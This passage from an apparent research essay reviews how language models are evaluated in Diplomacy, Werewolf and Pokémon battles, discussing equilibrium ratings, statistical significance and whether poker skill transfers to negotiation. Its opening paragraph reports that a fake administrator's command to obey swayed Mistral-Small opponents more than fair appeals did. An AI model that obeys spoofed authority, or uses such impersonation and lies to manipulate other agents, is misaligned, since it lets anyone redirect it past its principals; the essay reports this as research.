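Another experiment shows why the opponent matters in a game with conversation. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy rarely worked on Mistral-Small, which played the other six powers. Lies and apologies worked better, and a fake administrator's command to obey had the largest effect. A person would probably dismiss such a command, so success against a language model can depend more on the opponent's gullibility than on the player's diplomatic skill.

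Duffy and colleagues also asked whether friendships hold a strong player back. With negotiation, o3 scored 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.79). Without it, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points (p = 0.021). They suggest that o3 hesitated to attack its allies when it could negotiate. But the p-values imply standard errors of about 2.4 and 1.3 points, so the change in o3's lead is less than one standard error and could easily be chance.

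*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model with specialised programs, but only in the version of Diplomacy without messages. Each test placed one agent against six copies of another, so an agent equal to its opponents would be expected to score 14.3%. Before fine-tuning, the language model scored 0.2% against six copies of DipNet, an older program that imitates human players, when it had to order all its units at once. It scored 9.9% when it chose one unit's move at a time, and 29.4% after it was also fine-tuned on positions analysed with piKL.

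The trained model, DipLLM, also did slightly better than Cicero in a mixed group of programs, scoring 23.0% against 20.8%. The standard errors are 0.3 points or less, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Cicero played these games without its planning algorithm and, like the other programs, without messages. When Xu and colleagues switched the planning back on in a separate test, DipLLM still won more than an equal share of games against six Ciceros. This is a success for a trained language model at Diplomacy's tactics, but it is not evidence about negotiation or about how well models play without training.

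No one appears to have published a match between a general-purpose model and the complete Cicero. Duffy and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may play considerably better.

There is also no agreed standard for good negotiation. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in human players' messages, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologizing. All eight were positively correlated with gains in supply centres, and discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24. Given only data on how players had negotiated, a program could predict whether they would gain centres about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But players in strong positions may have more to discuss, so these correlations don't show which messages caused the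 gains.

### Werewolf and its equilibrium rating

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know who the other werewolves are, while the villagers know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves kill a villager, and each day everyone debates and votes to remove a suspect. Google DeepMind and Kaggle added the game to Game Arena in February 2026, and Kelly reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on its leaderboard, which ranks models by an "Equilibrium Rating".

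Kelly's announcement gives no formula, but the name matches a method in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). The method treats the evaluation as a game in which each player chooses a model to enter and the models' match results determine the payoffs. The simplest version is Nash averaging, which *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes for two-player zero-sum results. Nash averaging finds the equilibrium mixture of models, then rates each model by how well it does against that mixture.

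For example, suppose model A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each wins half its matches against the other two. Now someone enters an exact copy of C, which draws with the original:

| Model | Average score before the copy | Average score after the copy | Equilibrium rating, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% |

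By average score, B now appears to be the best model, but only because C, which it beats, is entered twice. In the equilibrium mixture, A and B each have a weight of one third, and C and its copy share the remaining third, so every rating stays at 50%. This property, called clone invariance, is useful on a leaderboard where one company may enter several similar models. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* extends it to games with more players and defines the equilibrium so that it is unique.

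"Equilibrium" here refers to the choice of which model to enter, so a high rating does not mean that a model plays Werewolf close to an equilibrium strategy. The rating also depends on the other entrants. If a new model D beat A, B and C every time, the equilibrium would be to always enter D, and in this simple version the other three ratings would fall to zero even though their play had not changed.

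A strong reference program would give the ratings a fixed point, but no Werewolf program has an established superhuman record. One reason is that theory defines good play only in simplified versions of the game. *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024) analyses it as a conflict between an informed minority and an uninformed majority. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026) considers a similar game based on the television show *The Traitors*. Since the loyal players have no real information, they can do no better than vote at random, but random voting lets the traitors coordinate their votes unnoticed. Under the proposed remedy, everyone votes for the person on their left, so anyone who votes differently stands out.

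Random elimination gives a simple benchmark. With seven players, one werewolf and a vote before each night's killing, the werewolf survives the three votes with probability 6/7 × 4/5 × 2/3, or about 46%, so the villagers win about 54% of games. Once players can talk or have special roles that provide information, they may do much better than chance, but how much better depends on how the others interpret what they say.

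Recent models can play such games. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complex relative of Werewolf. He describes evil teams carrying out elaborate secret plans and good teams uncovering them, though he sees limits in the models' long-term strategy. The models played only against one another, so the games have the same problem as poker contests without a fixed opponent.

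### Language models and specialists in Pokémon battles

Competitive Pokémon battles are much closer to heads-up poker. Two players each bring a team that the other can't fully see. They choose actions at the same time, and chance affects the result of each attack. The game is zero-sum, so the two-player equilibrium guarantee applies.

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that ran in the second half of 2025 and attracted more than 100 teams across two tracks. In the battling track, agents played under two sets of rules, based on the first and ninth generations of Pokémon games. Entrants battled one another and a set of agents that the organizers supplied, which gave the ratings a reference point that most language-model poker contests lack.

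Specialised programs took all 16 places in the finals, eight under each of two sets of rules. Teams that had built on the organizers' reinforcement-learning agents took 13 places, and a separate reinforcement-learning program took one. FoulPlay, which searches ahead through possible moves, took the other two and won the ninth-generation final by 50 battles to 14.

Karten and colleagues conclude that specialists play Pokémon battles far better than language models. The ranking is convincing, but the size of the gap is less clear because many language models ran short of time, then switched to a simpler backup method or lost on the clock. The organizers have since added a leaderboard with much longer time limits. The scores in their charts also can't be compared directly between the two groups, since language models are rated only against other language models and reinforcement-learning agents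 only against each other.

The organizers' language-model agents also had help. All of them used software that turned the battle into text and could search ahead. *PokéChamp* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of this software, estimated that its agent ranked between the top 30% and the top 10% of human players. Like GPT-5.5's result with PokerSkill, a score from such a system is ambiguous because it measures the model and the software together.

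The specialists are strong but not superhuman. Their usual measure is GXE, the estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen player from the online rankings. The organizers' best agent reached 82% against people in the first-generation game and 71% in the ninth. A raw win rate is much less informative. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) points out that online matchmaking pairs players of similar strength, so almost anyone who isn't far below human level wins about half their battles.

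### Does skill at poker predict skill at negotiation?

There are good reasons to doubt that the comparison carries over. Heads-up poker is zero-sum, so neither player has a reason to believe what the other says. Good players also hide their intentions and randomize. In Diplomacy, players need others to believe their promises, and an unpredictable ally is of little use. A model could therefore learn to balance its bluffs perfectly in poker without learning to build trust.

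The best evidence is a self-play program, described by Bakhtin and colleagues, that was superhuman at two-player Diplomacy but played poorly with several humans, even though the units and movement rules were the same. If strength doesn't carry over from two-player Diplomacy to the version with allies, there is little reason to assume that it carries over from poker. However, this program was specialised, and a language model trained on a great deal of writing about people may generalise better.

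Training experiments suggest that some social skill transfers between games. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three games involving teamwork and hidden roles. Against a fixed, larger opponent, its win rate rose from 33% to 81% in those games. In three other social games that it had not trained on, its win rate rose from 39% to 54%, a gain less than a third as large. A similar experiment could train a model on poker and test it on negotiation, but no one appears to have published one.

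Comparisons across models are harder to interpret. Karten and colleagues compared 16 models' Pokémon scores with their results on 49 standard benchmarks and called the skills "nearly orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated. Their figures don't support such a strong claim. The average absolute correlation was 0.45, and the highest was 0.77. With only 16 models, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.8.

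Other results suggest a closer connection with general ability. In *PokéAI*, Liu, Sui and colleagues (2025) found a strong correlation between models' battle results in the single-player game Pokémon Red and their ratings for language tasks. Duffy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.65 between Diplomacy scores and ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. If better models tend to be better at everything, poker and negotiation scores will rise together even if neither skill contributes to the other.

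Game Arena could provide a more direct test, because its models now play both poker and a bargaining game. Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 researchers to rate how much each of its ten games requires six abilities, including reasoning about uncertainty and understanding other people. These ratings show only what experts think the games demand, so testing whether skill carries over would require comparing the models' poker and bargaining results, preferably after accounting for their general ability. Even with 28 models, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.74.

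The scoring could also miss part of what makes a good negotiator. Game Arena reduces each contest to a win, a draw or a loss. If whoever earns more wins the bargaining, a model that gets 60 points while its partner gets 70 does worse than one that gets 10 while its partner gets 5. Like poker, this scoring rewards beating the other side rather than reaching a good deal.

### What carries over from poker

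Fixed reference opponents are the easiest part of the comparison to reuse. Cicero's code is public, so a researcher could seat one language model with six copies of Cicero and rotate the model through all seven powers. If the model played as well as Cicero, it would earn exactly one seventh of the score on average. The researcher would need at most about 400 games for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. Duffy and colleagues spent up to $250 on 20 games. At that rate, the language model would cost about $5,000, not counting the cost of running Cicero. A model might win by exploiting Cicero's habit of telling the truth about its plans, so a good score would need careful interpretation.

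A control seat is useful in Diplomacy too, but it removes less luck than in poker. Duffy and colleagues always tested models as France, so their results should be compared with what another copy of the opponent earns as France, which may not be one seventh. The Control in poker replayed the same cards, but Diplomacy has no cards to replay, and two games can diverge after the first message.

Repeated deals have equivalents in all three games. Pokémon agents can swap teams and play again, and Werewolf models can take turns in the same roles. In Diplomacy, Duffy and colleagues replayed a single critical turn between 30 and 120 times, using about one-eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would need. This method can compare two ways of negotiating in one position, but it doesn't measure whether a model can keep an alliance together for a whole game.

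Only part of AIVAT can be used in these games. In Pokémon, a tester who knows the odds of each attack could correct for lucky hits as for lucky cards. To correct for the hidden teams and the players' own random choices, the tester would need the probability of every action an agent might have taken. Some specialised programs can supply these probabilities, but language models usually can't. In Diplomacy and Werewolf, most of the uncertainty comes from what other players decide to say and do, and nobody knows the odds of those decisions.

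The equilibrium guarantee doesn't extend to Diplomacy, because it has more than two players, or to Werewolf, where several players must coordinate without knowing who is on their side. It does hold for Pokémon, but nobody can calculate how far an agent is from equilibrium, because there are about 10⁵⁶⁴ possible battle states, compared with 10¹⁶¹ decision points in the poker game Libratus played. Even the competition's winners could have large hidden weaknesses, as Slumbot did. Karten and colleagues have released 30 of their agents, so researchers could look for such weaknesses by training opponents to beat them.
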